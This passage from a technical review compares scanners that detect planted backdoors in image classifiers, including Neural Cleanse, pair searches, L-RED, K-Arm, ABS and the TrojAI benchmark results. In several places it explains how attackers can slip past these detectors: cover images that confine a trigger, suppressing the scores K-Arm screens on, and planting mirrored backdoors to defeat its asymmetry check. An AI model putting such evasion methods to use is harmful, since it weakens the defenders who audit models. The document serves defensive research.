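| Index of 2 or less | 1,287 | 54,696 |

The scanner did only slightly better than chance. It flagged 6.5% of the true targets, but also 5.4% of the labels that had no backdoor. At that second rate, it would have flagged about 74 of the targets instead of 89. Only 2.8% of the labels it flagged were real targets, compared with 2.3% for labels chosen at random.

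The flags average 2.3 per network. Neural Cleanse classifies a network as backdoored if it flags even one label, so it could have classified many of these networks correctly while flagging the wrong label. Counting correctly classified networks without checking the label would have made the method look far better than it was. However, the table sorts labels by the index alone, so some of the 3,096 non-target labels may have had unusually large masks, which Neural Cleanse would normally ignore.

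Loosening the threshold doesn't fix the test. Tang and colleagues also measured the share of innocent labels the scanner flags when the threshold is loose enough to catch 95% of the true targets. For universal backdoors in the traffic-sign networks, it was 9.4%, or about four innocent labels per network. They consider this negligible, which seems generous, since a defender would have to investigate each one. For the confined backdoors it was 95.3%, no better than flagging 95% of all labels at random.

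They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with 320 networks of each kind, taking cover images from three classes. At the same detection level, the false-alarm rates were 5.4% for universal backdoors and 92.5% for confined ones. The scanner did hardly better with CIFAR-10's ten classes than it had with 43 in the earlier comparison.

These results fit the lower bound on δ(t), which a trigger confined to one class barely affects. Tang and colleagues found that in networks with class 0 as the source and classes 1 to 19 as targets, the targets' mask sizes fell among those of ordinary labels.

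The comparison between universal and confined backdoors leaves out the leaky ones in between, which a smaller experiment in the same paper partly covers. Tang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on five backdoored networks whose triggers redirected different shares of images across all classes. The more images a trigger redirected, the smaller the mask Neural Cleanse recovered for the target label. At 50%, the mask was smaller than those of three quarters of the other labels, and Tang and colleagues count it as an outlier from that share upward.

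Falling below the first quartile is a much looser standard than Neural Cleanse's, since a quarter of clean labels do so too. If mask sizes are spread evenly around the median, the first quartile is one MAD below it. That gives an anomaly index of 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, while Neural Cleanse requires 2. The results from the five networks support the claim that leakage shrinks the mask, but they don't establish that 50% leakage is enough for detection.

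Tang and colleagues argue that a method that finds only 6.5% of the targets of confined backdoors cannot guide a divide-and-conquer search, so the defender still needs a number of searches proportional to K². Their experiment doesn't test a divide-and-conquer search directly, because it pooled all the other classes and never tried smaller groups. It does show that the first step of any such search would have little signal, since the mask for the true target was almost indistinguishable from the rest with 42 classes in the pool.

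## Controlled comparisons: one search per label against one per class pair

Wang and colleagues detected the backdoor in one digit classifier with a pair search, but they report no result for the ordinary label search on the same model. If the trigger also worked on most of the other digits, the label search might have found it too, so the trial doesn't show that detection required searching by pair. A more informative test would run both searches on the same models, include clean models, and vary the number of source classes.

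### How the pair detector works

Xiang and colleagues ran a test of this kind in their study of trained classifiers. Their detector looks for a faint change v that the attacker adds to the pixel values, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that covers part of the image. For each ordered pair of classes s and t, the goal is the smallest v that satisfies

share of clean images x of class s with f(x + v) = t ≥ π

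They set π to 0.8 and measure size by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The search only approximates this goal. It starts with no change and takes small steps that raise the average probability the model gives to t, stopping as soon as 80% of the images of s have flipped. The change tends to grow with every step, so stopping early keeps it small without a size penalty. The defender therefore has no penalty weight λ to adjust, unlike in Neural Cleanse.

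The detector can find a backdoor even when the attacker's trigger isn't unusually small. Xiang and colleagues trained 25 extra models with a chessboard trigger of norm 1.2, six times as strong as the one in their main experiment. Class pairs without a backdoor needed changes of about the same size, with an average norm of about 1.24. But the search recovered much fainter chessboards, with norms around 0.10, and the detector found all 25 backdoors. The inequality δ(s→t) ≤ |T| sets only an upper limit on the change needed, and these models responded to the pattern at about a twelfth of its trained strength.

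A ten-class model gives 90 sizes. The detector fits G, a Gamma distribution (a right-skewed curve for positive quantities), to the reciprocals of normal sizes. A backdoor with one target can affect at most K − 1 pairs, so the fit leaves out the K − 1 largest reciprocals, or nine here.

In a clean model, the nine values left out are the upper end of an ordinary distribution. A curve fitted to the other 81 as if they were the whole set would fall off too quickly, making the nine look abnormal. Xiang and colleagues correct for this by fitting the distribution on the condition that all 81 values lie below the smallest of the nine. They then extend the curve upwards to calculate the p-value, the probability that the largest of 90 values from this distribution would be at least as large as the largest one observed.

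When they fitted the curve to all 90 values, without the exclusion, the detector found only about half of the backdoors in each group of models, because the data used to define normal included the abnormal pairs.

### The same trigger with one source class or nine

The main experiment used four groups of 25 CIFAR-10 models. Two were the groups with automobiles as the only source class and trucks as the target, one with the four-pixel trigger and the other with the faint chessboard. The third used the chessboard at the same strength, but its mislabelled images came from all nine non-target classes, 100 from each. The fourth group was clean. Both detectors had 100 clean images per class.

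| Detector | Four pixels, one source | Chessboard, one source | Chessboard, nine sources | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair detector | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Neural Cleanse, standard L1 size | 36% | 16% | 100% | 84% |
| Neural Cleanse, L2 size | 56% | 64% | 100% | 72% |
| Neural Cleanse, L1 size, 50% of images | 36% | 16% | 88% | 96% |

Xiang and colleagues judged their own pair detector more strictly than Neural Cleanse. Both had to identify the right target, but the pair detector also had to identify a correct source. If they had required only the target, the pair detector would have scored 100% on the single-source chessboard models.

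The chessboard models show the effect of the number of source classes. Both groups had the same kind of trigger, trigger strength, data set and network design, and similar numbers of poisoned images (1,000 and 900). Standard Neural Cleanse identified the target in all 25 models with nine source classes but in only 4 of the 25 with one. The faint trigger alone therefore can't explain its failure, although Neural Cleanse was designed for patches. For the four-pixel trigger, the effects of trigger type and number of source classes can't be separated, because the experiment had no nine-source version.

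The pairing of classes explains only part of the gap between 16% and 92%. How a scanner measures size evidently matters too, at least for faint patterns spread over the entire image, whose masks can have a large L1 norm. Measuring the mask by its L2 norm instead raised detection on the single-source chessboard models to 64%, but it also flagged 7 of the 25 clean models, compared with 4 for the standard version.

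Changing the threshold would not have fixed the standard version. Its highest anomaly indices for the single-source chessboard models overlapped with those for the clean models, so any threshold low enough to catch most of the backdoors would also have flagged many clean models.

These runs also differed from the original Neural Cleanse in using a fixed λ and requiring 80% of the images to flip instead of 99%. With nine equal classes, a pattern can fail on one whole class and still meet the 80% requirement, but it can't fail on two. Lowering the requirement to 50% did not help with the single-source models, which is consistent with the earlier calculation that a trigger confined to its source class flips only 11% of the images by itself.

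The pair detector was less sensitive to its settings. On the four-pixel models, it found at least 80% of the backdoors at every π Xiang and colleagues tried between 0.4 and 0.9. Raising the p-value threshold from 5% to 20% should in theory have produced about five false alarms among the 25 clean models. It produced none because, they explain, the values from clean models had a thinner upper tail than the fitted Gamma distribution.

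Searching once per class pair was also slightly faster. Scanning a four-pixel model took 698 seconds on average, compared with 912 for Neural Cleanse on the same type of graphics processor, even though it required 90 searches instead of ten. Both methods would need the same total number of backpropagations if every search took the same number of iterations, but label searches usually take more.

The experiment was limited, however. All 50 single-source backdoors made models misclassify automobiles as trucks, two classes that look alike. The detector raised no false alarms on 25 clean models, but with so small a sample, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 11%. Later tests of the same detector found considerably more false alarms.

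### Similar classes and patch triggers

For some pairs of classes, a small change is enough to flip images from one to the other because the model already confuses them. If a clean model classifies 10% of cats as dogs, the cat-to-dog search starts with those images already flipped and may find a change small enough to look like a backdoor trigger.

Xiang and colleagues correct for this head start. Their detector records the size of the change and the share of images flipped after each step of the search. It then fits a curve to these points and extends the curve backwards to estimate how large a change would have raised the model's confusion from zero to its initial 10%. It adds that amount to the final size.

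In the experiment, the correction helped identify one more four-pixel backdoor, 24 instead of 23. The uncorrected detector had raised no false alarms on clean models, so the experiment did not test the correction's main purpose, which is to remove them. The correction also cannot help when two classes look alike but the model rarely confuses them. The initial confusion is then zero and so is the correction, but a small change may still be enough to turn one class into the other. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

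Patches are a more serious limitation. A patch replaces the pixels beneath it, so what it adds varies between images, and no single added change reproduces it exactly. The basic pair detector failed in a supplementary test with the kind of patch that Neural Cleanse assumes. A generalised version succeeded by searching for a change to the first layer's output instead of the image. This version detected 88%, 100% and 100% of the backdoored models in the three main groups, with no false alarms on the clean ones. Both versions detected a trigger that multiplied pixel values by 1.02.

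The main comparison therefore used triggers that suited the pair detector. Its results provide little evidence of how Neural Cleanse would compare with a pair search on source-specific patches.

### L-RED: one search per target with learned weights

The pair detector needs enough clean images of every single class, which is its chief practical drawback. In *L-RED*, Xiang and colleagues go back to one search per target but let the search learn which source classes matter. As before, q(s) is the share of images of class s that the current pattern sends to the target, and w(s) is the weight of that class. Write Q for the weighted total, Σ w(s) · q(s). Each search then runs as follows:

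1. Start with no pattern and equal weights.
2. Change the pattern by one small step that raises the weighted average of the target's log-probability.
3. Calculate q(s) for each class and Q for all of them. Stop if Q has reached 0.9.
4. Otherwise, set a temperature T = −log Q and give each class the new weight

w(s) = exp(q(s)/T) / Σ exp(q(c)/T)

where the sum runs over all classes c except the target. Then return to step 2.

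The search concentrates on particular source classes only after the pattern has begun to flip images. Until then, the weights are equal. Early on, Q is small and the temperature is high, which keeps the weights close together. At Q = 0.1, the temperature is about 2.3, and a class whose images have all flipped gets only about 1.5 times the weight of a class with no flipped images. At Q = 0.8, the temperature is about 0.22 and the ratio is nearly 90.

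For example, suppose the search for label 4 has reached a pattern that flips all the 7s, 90% of two other digits and 10% of the remaining six. With equal weights, Q is 0.38, so a search like Neural Cleanse's would have to enlarge the pattern to reach 0.9. L-RED can reach 0.9 by updating only the weights. After five updates, Q is about 0.95, with roughly half of the weight on 7 and a quarter on each of the two digits that flip 90% of the time.

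The weights in the real experiments looked similar. For the ten models with a small square trigger and airplanes as the only source, Xiang and colleagues found that airplanes received by far the largest average weight. Birds and ships, which had more leakage than the other classes, also received some weight.

After all K searches, the detector fits a Gamma distribution to every reciprocal size except the largest, then tests whether the largest is consistent with that distribution. The p-value is 1 − G(r)^K. The exponent is K rather than K(K − 1) because each label has only one size.

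*L-RED* compares this method with the pair detector and with a uniform search, the same method with the weights held equal. The trigger in each of the 60 backdoored CIFAR-10 models was either a faint pattern over the whole image or a 2-by-2 square that slightly changed one colour channel. A detection counted only if the method identified the right target.

| Search | Clean images per class | One source | Three sources | Nine sources | Clean models flagged |
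|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 8 | 7 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 3 of 10 |
| Uniform | 8 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| L-RED | 8 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| L-RED | 2 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 10 |

With eight images per class, the pair detector found fewer backdoors than the uniform search, 29 against 37, and did better only for a single source class. Searching by pair evidently doesn't help when each search has too few images. The required success rate was 90%, so all eight images had to flip. A single image that is hard to flip can then inflate the trigger size for the backdoored pair.

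The shortage of images may not be the whole explanation. Xiang and colleagues earlier detected over 80% of the four-pixel backdoors with ten images per class. Here the pair detector found 21 of the 30 whole-image patterns but only 8 of the 30 squares, which also changed just four pixels. Two fewer images per class seem unlikely to account for such a drop. The network, the required success rate and the exact triggers also changed, and *L-RED* does not explain the drop.

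L-RED's perfect score shows that it makes better use of a small set of images. The paper doesn't compare L-RED with the pair detector when the defender has 100 images per class, so the score doesn't show that L-RED would do better in that case.

L-RED's time savings also come from needing fewer images. With eight images per class, L-RED took 482 to 636 seconds per model, depending on the group, and the pair detector took 394 to 541. L-RED's ten searches, each over nine classes, therefore took slightly longer than the pair detector's 90 searches, each over one class. With two images per class, L-RED's time fell to between 129 and 169 seconds.

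On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, L-RED used one image per class and finished in under three hours. Xiang and colleagues say the pair detector needs several days, which is plausible because it runs 9,900 searches instead of 100. They scanned one backdoored and one clean model for each of four data sets, including CIFAR-100 and the German traffic signs, and L-RED classified all eight models correctly. But only one of the four backdoors had a single source class. The CIFAR-100 backdoor had 15 source classes and the traffic-sign backdoor had 12.

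L-RED may not do as well against a tightly confined trigger. Suppose the pattern flips all the 7s but only 5% of each of the other eight digits. Equal weights give Q = 0.16. If the pattern stays the same, repeated updates to the weights raise Q to only about 0.23, where it settles with a weight of 0.19 on 7. The temperature stays too high for the weight to concentrate on the 7s, so the pattern has to grow until it flips other digits as well, much as in Neural Cleanse.

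With two source digits instead of one, the same calculation gives a Q above 0.9. In ten-class models, the difficulty therefore arises mainly when there is a single source class and very little leakage. This follows from the published formula, not from an experiment. The pattern the search finds might still be small enough to stand out, but some of L-RED's success on single-source backdoors may have depended on leakage.

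### A detector for visible triggers

Trigger size is a poor clue to a backdoor when the trigger is a visible object, such as sunglasses or a tennis ball. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020) therefore fix the size in advance and measure how often a pattern of that size can cause misclassification.

For each pair of classes, the detector puts a small square in the same place on every clean image of the source class. It optimises the colours inside the square and records the share of images that the model then assigns to the target class. Xiang and colleagues call this share the maximum achievable misclassification fraction. The detector repeats the search with squares of several widths, from 8% to 22% of the image's width (three to seven pixels on a 32-pixel-wide image), and averages the results. It flags the model as backdoored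 if the average for any pair exceeds a threshold.

The method relies on two properties of visible triggers. First, an attacker who wants the object to look natural has to put it in different places in different training images, so the network learns to respond to it almost anywhere. The defender can therefore place the square wherever is convenient. Second, part of the object is often enough to activate the backdoor. When Xiang and colleagues cropped their triggers to 64% of the original size, the triggers still worked on 40% to 96% of source images.

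Attackers who use visible triggers also have a practical reason to choose a single source class. A rainbow looks natural in photographs of airplanes but would look strange in most photographs of frogs. Few objects may suit every class well enough to escape notice by people checking the training data.

Xiang and colleagues tested nine networks with single-source backdoors, covering five data sets, along with a clean counterpart for each. In all nine, the class pair the attacker had chosen had the highest average. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 would have separated the backdoored networks from the clean ones. Neural Cleanse detected only two of the nine, even after the researchers tuned λ by hand for each one, and they attribute those two detections to leakage. Their own detector also detected three backdoors that used every non-target class as a source.

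Nine networks, each with a different trigger, are a varied but small sample. The range of thresholds comes from these same networks, so it may not hold on a new data set. The detector also needs a fair amount of data. Six of the nine scans used 200 clean images per class. In a test on one of those networks, the gap between clean and backdoored was clear only with more than ten images per class, because a small square can make a clean network misclassify a handful of images.

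Whether the square works in any position depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. Xiang and colleagues trained one network with a butterfly that always appeared in the bottom left corner. At test time, the butterfly worked on 99.7% of images when it was in that exact spot, 47.8% when they moved it up one row of pixels, 14.4% when they moved it one column to the right, and 4.1% when they placed it at random.

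They conclude that a fixed position makes an attack weak. This is reasonable for physical objects in front of a camera, but an attacker who edits image files can put the trigger in exactly the same place every time, as Neural Cleanse did with its white square. A scan that puts its square in a different corner could miss such a backdoor.

Computation time is another obstacle, since the method repeats every pair search for each width. For a network with 100 classes and 32-pixel images, five widths require 49,500 searches. Xiang and colleagues leave to future work a more efficient version for models with thousands of classes.

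### Tests on models trained with cover images

None of the papers that introduced these detectors tested them on backdoors confined by cover images. Xiang and colleagues describe cover images as a subject for later work in the closing section of their study of trained classifiers. The experiments in *L-RED* and on visible triggers used only mislabelled images from the source classes. Wang and colleagues mention no cover images in their single trial. Every detection rate so far in this comparison therefore comes from backdoors that could leak to other classes.

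Five years later, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) ran the missing test for two of the detectors. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, they compared the pair detector and Neural Cleanse on models with and without cover images. For each mislabelled image, they added one correctly labelled image that carried the trigger and came from a class outside the attack. To make detection harder, they used as little poison as they could while keeping the attack success rate high. They present the attack as new, although it works in essentially the same way as the targeted contamination attack of Tang and colleagues.

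The table gives the share of scans in which each detector found the backdoor and named the right target. The backdoors were all in CIFAR-10 models, and each had one source class.

| Trigger | Pair detector, no cover images | Pair detector, cover images | Neural Cleanse, no cover images | Neural Cleanse, cover images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard | 100% | 90% | 70% | 42% |
| One pixel | 100% | 84% | 78% | 10% |
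| Blended pattern | 90% | 78% | 60% | 48% |
| Patch | 10% | 12% | 94% | 48% |

With cover images, the pair detector lost between 10 and 16 percentage points on the first three triggers. Neural Cleanse lost 12 points on the blended pattern, 28 on the chessboard and 68 on the single pixel. The larger losses would be expected if leakage had been helping the label search. The pair detector's added change cannot imitate patches, so its results on them had little room to fall. Neural Cleanse still did better on patches, even with cover images.

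Neural Cleanse found confined backdoors far more often here than in Tang and colleagues' traffic-sign experiments, where it flagged 6.5% of the true targets. The small number of cover images may have left more leakage, making the backdoors easier to find. The data sets, networks and ways of counting also differ, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The comparison between the detectors is less controlled than it looks in the table, because the pair detector had 100 clean images per class and Neural Cleanse had ten. Each figure also comes from ten models, each scanned five times, so the 50 scans are not independent. The pair detector raised false alarms in 38% of scans of clean models, and Neural Cleanse did so in 28%. In the original study, the pair detector raised none on 25 clean models with the same number of images per class.

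On models with more classes, both detectors had ten images per class. The pair detector no longer outperformed Neural Cleanse on traffic-sign models that Yang and colleagues trained with seven source classes and cover images from other classes. It found 18% to 40% of these backdoors, depending on the trigger, while Neural Cleanse found 18% to 58%. The pair detector also flagged 58% of clean scans, compared with 38% for Neural Cleanse.

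On a set of photographs in 40 classes, by contrast, Neural Cleanse found more of the confined backdoors than the pair detector only when the trigger was a patch (84% against 40%). The pair detector found 2 to 12 percentage points more with the other three triggers. Neural Cleanse also flagged 90% of the scans of clean models, while the pair detector flagged none.

The paper proposes penalising any candidate trigger that resembles the target class's ordinary features inside the network. A trigger for "truck" should then be less likely to succeed just by looking like part of a truck. With this penalty, the pair detector found 90% to 100% of the confined chessboard, one-pixel and blended backdoors in CIFAR-10, and its false alarms fell from 38% to 28%. It still found only 16% of the confined patch backdoors.

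Yang and colleagues did not test L-RED or the detector for visible triggers, so none of these papers reports how either performs when cover images limit the backdoor to its source classes.

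## Benchmark scans: speed and false alarms on thousands of models

The comparisons so far covered a few dozen models at a time, usually trained by the people who designed the detectors. The TrojAI programme provided a larger and more independent test. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started it in 2020 and paid several teams to build scanners. Evaluators at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and elsewhere trained the models and ran the tests. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

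In each round, the teams received a set of models and could study which ones had backdoors. Each team then submitted its scanner as a sealed software package, and NIST ran it offline on a hidden set of similar models. The scanner had to finish the whole set within a time limit. Because the teams never saw the hidden models, they couldn't inspect suspicious ones by eye.

The models in the first four rounds classified invented traffic signs that the evaluators had pasted onto street photographs. A trigger was a plain coloured polygon or, from round 2, sometimes an Instagram-style colour filter over the whole picture. All the models in round 1 had five classes, and NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* does not list the number of source classes among the factors varied. The design included source-specific backdoors from round 2, for which NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* specifies 5 to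 25 classes and triggers that attack one class, two classes or all of them. Round 3 kept this design, according to NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, but added adversarial training, in which a model also learns from images altered to mislead it. Round 4 also had source-specific backdoors, and Shen and colleagues show one that makes a model classify images of class 13 as class 1.

TrojAI's evaluators often used what amount to cover images. Reese and colleagues explain that they also put the trigger on images from other classes during training, so that the model would learn the intended change from source to target and not just respond to the patch. That makes TrojAI a harder test of confined backdoors than experiments that poison a single class and let the trigger work on other classes too.

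### Why a shortlist can drop the true label

The hidden set in round 2 had 144 models and a limit of 24 hours, or ten minutes per model. A model with 23 classes has 23 possible label searches and 506 pair searches, so a scanner that ran them all would have just over a second for each.

One way to save time, suggested by the faster version of Neural Cleanse, is to run every search briefly and finish only those for the labels with the smallest masks. Shen and colleagues call this step pre-selection, and it discarded the true target in the 14-label model described earlier.

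Early in a search, mask size is a poor guide to which label has a backdoor. The first pattern that flips 99% of the images may cover much of the picture even if a tiny one would work, and the optimiser needs many more steps to shrink it. A label without a backdoor can start with a smaller mask that soon stops shrinking, because no tiny pattern exists for it. In one model that Shen and colleagues plotted, the target label's mask started large and stayed larger than many others until the fifth stage of the search, but eventually became the smallest.

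They also sampled 100 backdoored models from each of the first four rounds and ran every search for two short stages. The true target had the smallest mask in only 60% to 70% of the models. Continuing the promising searches raised the share to about 90%. A longer trial for every label would be a slow fix, because models from different rounds needed different numbers of stages and 20 stages would take hundreds of passes through the images.

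### How K-Arm divides its time

K-Arm is based on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each slot machine corresponds to a trigger search, and K is the number of searches. A model with ten classes has ten label searches and 90 pair searches, so K is 100.

K-Arm works in short turns. During a turn, the program continues one search until it finds a smaller mask that still flips more than 99% of the images, or gives up after ten passes through them. A scan proceeds as follows:

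1. Discard the searches that look unpromising from the model's scores on clean images.
2. Give each remaining search two turns as a warm-up.
3. Choose the next search. With probability 30%, pick one at random; otherwise pick the one with the highest priority.
4. Give that search one turn, update its priority and return to step 3. Stop when a mask is small enough or time runs out.
5. Report a backdoor if the smallest mask is below a fixed size.

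The random choices give a neglected search a chance to recover from a bad start. The priority combines how fast a mask has been shrinking with how small it is:

priority = (first size − current size) / time spent + 100,000 / current size

The published formula subtracts the two sizes in the opposite order. That would penalise shrinkage, but according to the accompanying explanation, the formula should reward it.

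Suppose that in ten seconds the mask for a clean label shrinks from 1,200 to 1,000 and the mask for the true target shrinks from 5,000 to 3,000. The clean label's priority is 20 + 100 = 120, while the target's is 200 + 33 = 233. The program therefore works on the target next, even though its mask is three times as large. A shortlist by size would have ranked the clean label higher. Later, when all the masks shrink slowly, the second term, which is larger for smaller masks, dominates and the program concentrates on the smallest.

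Step 5 replaces the label-outlier test with a size threshold. The outlier test needs comparable mask sizes for all labels, but K-Arm leaves most of its searches unfinished, so their masks are larger than they need to be. Shen and colleagues use a threshold of 300 for TrojAI models, equal to a solid patch covering about 0.6% of a 224-by-224-pixel image, and 350 for ImageNet models, which classify photographs into 1,000 classes. But a sensible threshold depends on the images and the networks. Shen and colleagues tried values from 100 to 500, along with other settings, on 40 round 2 models that they already knew to be clean or backdoored, and a company that has downloaded a single model has no such collection to test on.

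The pre-screening in step 1 relies on a side effect of poisoning. If the training set contains 7s with a white square and the label 4, the model also learns to associate some ordinary features of a 7 with the label 4. A clean 7 should therefore get a fairly high score for 4, though 7 still scores highest. K-Arm keeps a pair search only if the target's score is among the top 25% of labels for at least 90% of the clean source images. For a label search, the threshold is 65% of all clean images. This check takes one pass through the network per image and no optimisation.

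The rule for pairs guarantees a large saving of time, because at most about 28% of labels (0.25 / 0.9) can be in the top 25% for 90% of the images. An attacker who knows the rule can train the model to suppress the scores it relies on, which Shen and colleagues also tried. The rule doesn't address false alarms, because it also keeps innocent pairs of similar classes. A picture of a cat, for example, normally gets a fairly high score for "dog".

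### Results on 3,231 models

Shen and colleagues ran K-Arm on the 3,231 models in the training sets of rounds 1 to 4 that were either clean or had polygon triggers. On the round 1 models, which have five classes, K-Arm reached 90% accuracy in 276 seconds per model, while Neural Cleanse reached 72% in 624 seconds.

The later rounds are more relevant to source-specific backdoors. They have more clean models than backdoored ones because the test excluded models with filter triggers but kept all the clean ones. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports 276 backdoored and 552 clean models in round 2, 252 and 504 in round 3, and 143 and 504 in round 4. A scanner that labeled every model clean would be right 67% of the time in rounds 2 and 3 and 78% of the time in round 4. The table shows accuracy and average seconds per model.

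| Method | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass every model | 67% | 67% | 78% |
| Neural Cleanse | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s |
| Pre-selection | 51%, 3,708 s | 58%, 3,483 s | 55%, 3,210 s |
| K-Arm, basic | 76%, 1,957 s | 79%, 1,740 s | 82%, 1,624 s |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 75%, 141 s | 79%, 166 s | 80%, 111 s |
| Full K-Arm | 89%, 341 s | 91%, 291 s | 89%, 204 s |

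Neural Cleanse needed more than eight hours per model, so the full K-Arm was roughly 90 to 150 times as fast. Most of the gain over basic K-Arm came from pre-screening, which cut the time by a factor of 10 to 15 and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The full version's added check for natural features roughly doubled the time. Without that check, K-Arm was only a few points better than labeling every model clean in round 4, and pre-selection was worse than doing so in all three rounds.

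These figures pool universal and source-specific backdoors, but they allow a rough lower bound on the share of source-specific backdoors that K-Arm detected in round 2. If the designers used one source class, two source classes and all classes equally often, about 184 of the 276 backdoors were source-specific. At 89% accuracy, K-Arm misclassified about 91 of the 828 models. Even if every error was a missed source-specific backdoor, K-Arm detected about half of the 184. The real share was probably higher, since some of the errors must have been false alarms.

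The hidden test sets gave similar results. These results also pool the two kinds of backdoor, but this time they include filter triggers. TrojAI measures performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one; random guessing gives 0.5. K-Arm scored 0.90 or 0.91 in each of the four rounds, ranking first twice and second twice. Neural Cleanse exceeded the time limit in all four.

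In a separate test, Shen and colleagues scanned ImageNet models for source-specific backdoors, using only six backdoored models, each with a different network design, and seven clean ones. Full K-Arm classified all 13 correctly in about 4,000 seconds per model. Without the check for natural features, it got 11 right. Pre-selection got seven right and took 171,000 seconds. Neural Cleanse had not finished after more than a million seconds, or about twelve days.

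A perfect score on so few models leaves K-Arm's true error rates uncertain. It could miss almost 40% of such backdoors and still have a one-in-twenty chance of catching all six, and its false-alarm rate could be as high as 35%. The test also presumably covered only some of the pairs, because basic K-Arm took 86,000 seconds. Divided among the million possible searches, that is less than a tenth of a second each, far too little for two turns of optimisation.

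### Natural features

Pasting a dog's nose onto a picture of a cat may be enough to make a classifier label it "dog". The classifier learned from ordinary photographs that such noses belong to dogs. A trigger search can find the nose, or something like it, and report it as a backdoor even though no one planted one.

In a clean ImageNet model downloaded from a public collection, Liu and colleagues found a 25-by-25-pixel patch that made the model label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. The patch contained what look like a junco's eyes and beak. In a clean TrojAI model, two of the signs were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. The search produced a patch resembling one sign's symbol and used it to turn the other sign into that one.

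A label search is less prone to this mistake, because adding a junco's beak to a picture of a truck won't make a model classify it as a junco. A label search also misses confined backdoors, because their triggers likewise work only on certain classes. Searching by pair finds both backdoors and natural features.

The number of false alarms depends on how large a trigger the scanner accepts. Liu and colleagues measured this with ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), a scanner that raises the activity of individual neurons, looks for ones that consistently push the output towards one label, and then optimises a trigger to activate them. The real polygon triggers in round 2 covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. ABS flagged 218 of the 552 clean models with a limit of 900 pixels, and more than 400 with a limit of 3,200, which would allow for the largest real triggers.

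A shortage of clean images adds to the problem. Round 4 supplied only two to five per class, compared with 10 to 20 in rounds 2 and 3. A meaningless pattern can easily change how a model classifies two images. With a trigger size limit of 1,200 pixels, ABS flagged 355 of the 504 clean models in round 4.

In October 2020, the organisers told the teams in *Round 3 is Now Live!* (Kulp-McDowall, 2020) that the programme was moving straight to round 3, partly because they were concerned about false positives in the round 2 data. The adversarial training in round 3 was meant to push classes further apart, so that small natural features would no longer convert one into another. Liu and colleagues reported that this helped, but that ABS still raised many false alarms when they allowed large triggers.

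Whether a natural feature should count as a false alarm depends on what the defender wants to know. Liu and colleagues argue that a model's creator shouldn't be blamed for a resemblance between two birds, and that users need to know whether someone has tampered with the model. Reese and colleagues stress that an attacker can also exploit accidental weaknesses, which they call natural trojans. A defender who worries mainly about misclassification has reason to care about both tampering and natural trojans.

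Natural triggers and planted backdoors may need different repairs. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean CIFAR-10 models with natural triggers and five with source-specific backdoors, using images that carried the trigger but kept their correct labels. The average size of the smallest trigger that still worked grew from 19 to 97 for the planted backdoors, but only from about 26 to 60 for the natural triggers. Accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point in the backdoored models and 2.8 in the clean ones. With only five models in each group, this is early evidence, but it fits the idea that retraining can remove a model's response to an arbitrary patch more easily than its response to the features it uses to tell classes apart.

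### Comparing both directions

K-Arm's check for natural features is based on symmetry. If two signs differ only in a small symbol, a small patch should turn the first into the second, and another small patch should do the reverse. A backdoor from class s to class t affects only that direction, so turning t into s should take as large a patch as it would in a clean model.

Whenever the full K-Arm works on a pair, it therefore also runs the search in the opposite direction. It replaces the priority of the pair with a ratio:

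priority of s→t / priority of t→s

A high ratio means the trigger from s to t is much smaller, or has been shrinking much faster, than the one from t to s. The check applies only to pair searches; Shen and colleagues report that label searches rarely flag natural features as backdoors.

In the round 4 model with a backdoor from class 13 to class 1, the search found a tiny patch that changed class 13 to class 1, but finding one for the opposite direction was much harder. In a clean model from the same round, classes 4 and 20 looked alike, and the triggers between them were similarly small in both directions.

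Adding the check raised accuracy by 14 percentage points in round 2, 12 in round 3 and 9 in round 4. Over the same rounds, ROC-AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.89, from 0.80 to 0.91 and from 0.79 to 0.89. Because these gains are measured on pooled models, they don't show how many real backdoors the check rejected along with the natural features. Among the 13 ImageNet models, the check corrected two errors.

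The assumption of asymmetry is weakest for a backdoor between similar classes. Suppose the white square, with a norm of 16, turns only 7s into 4s, and turning a 4 into a 7 takes a mask with a norm of 70. The check detects the backdoor because the two sizes are far apart. But if the square turns 7s into 1s, a mask with a norm of 20 might be enough to turn a 1 into a 7, since the two digits differ by a short bar. The sizes would then be similar, and K-Arm would tend to classify the planted trigger as a natural feature.

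Few TrojAI backdoors probably had source and target signs that looked alike, since NIST lists the target class among the factors it recorded but did not control. The automobile-to-truck backdoors in Xiang and colleagues' comparison would be a more demanding test. An attacker could also deliberately make both directions easy by planting two backdoors, one from 7 to 4 and another from 4 to 7. Planting several is practical, since TrojAI models could hold as many as four triggers with different sources and targets.

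Asymmetry between two classes does not prove tampering. A patch can change a model's answer by hiding a strong feature of the source class without adding anything from the target class, and the reverse change may need a larger pattern. Such a pair of classes would look backdoored even in a clean model.

### Comparing features inside the network

EX-RAY takes a trigger that another scanner has found and, instead of relying on its size, checks whether it works through the same internal features that normally distinguish the source class from the target. If it does, Liu and colleagues consider the trigger natural.

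The method looks at one of the last layers before the output, where each neuron (or group of neurons that responds to the same feature) has come to represent something fairly abstract, such as a red border. It then makes two comparisons:

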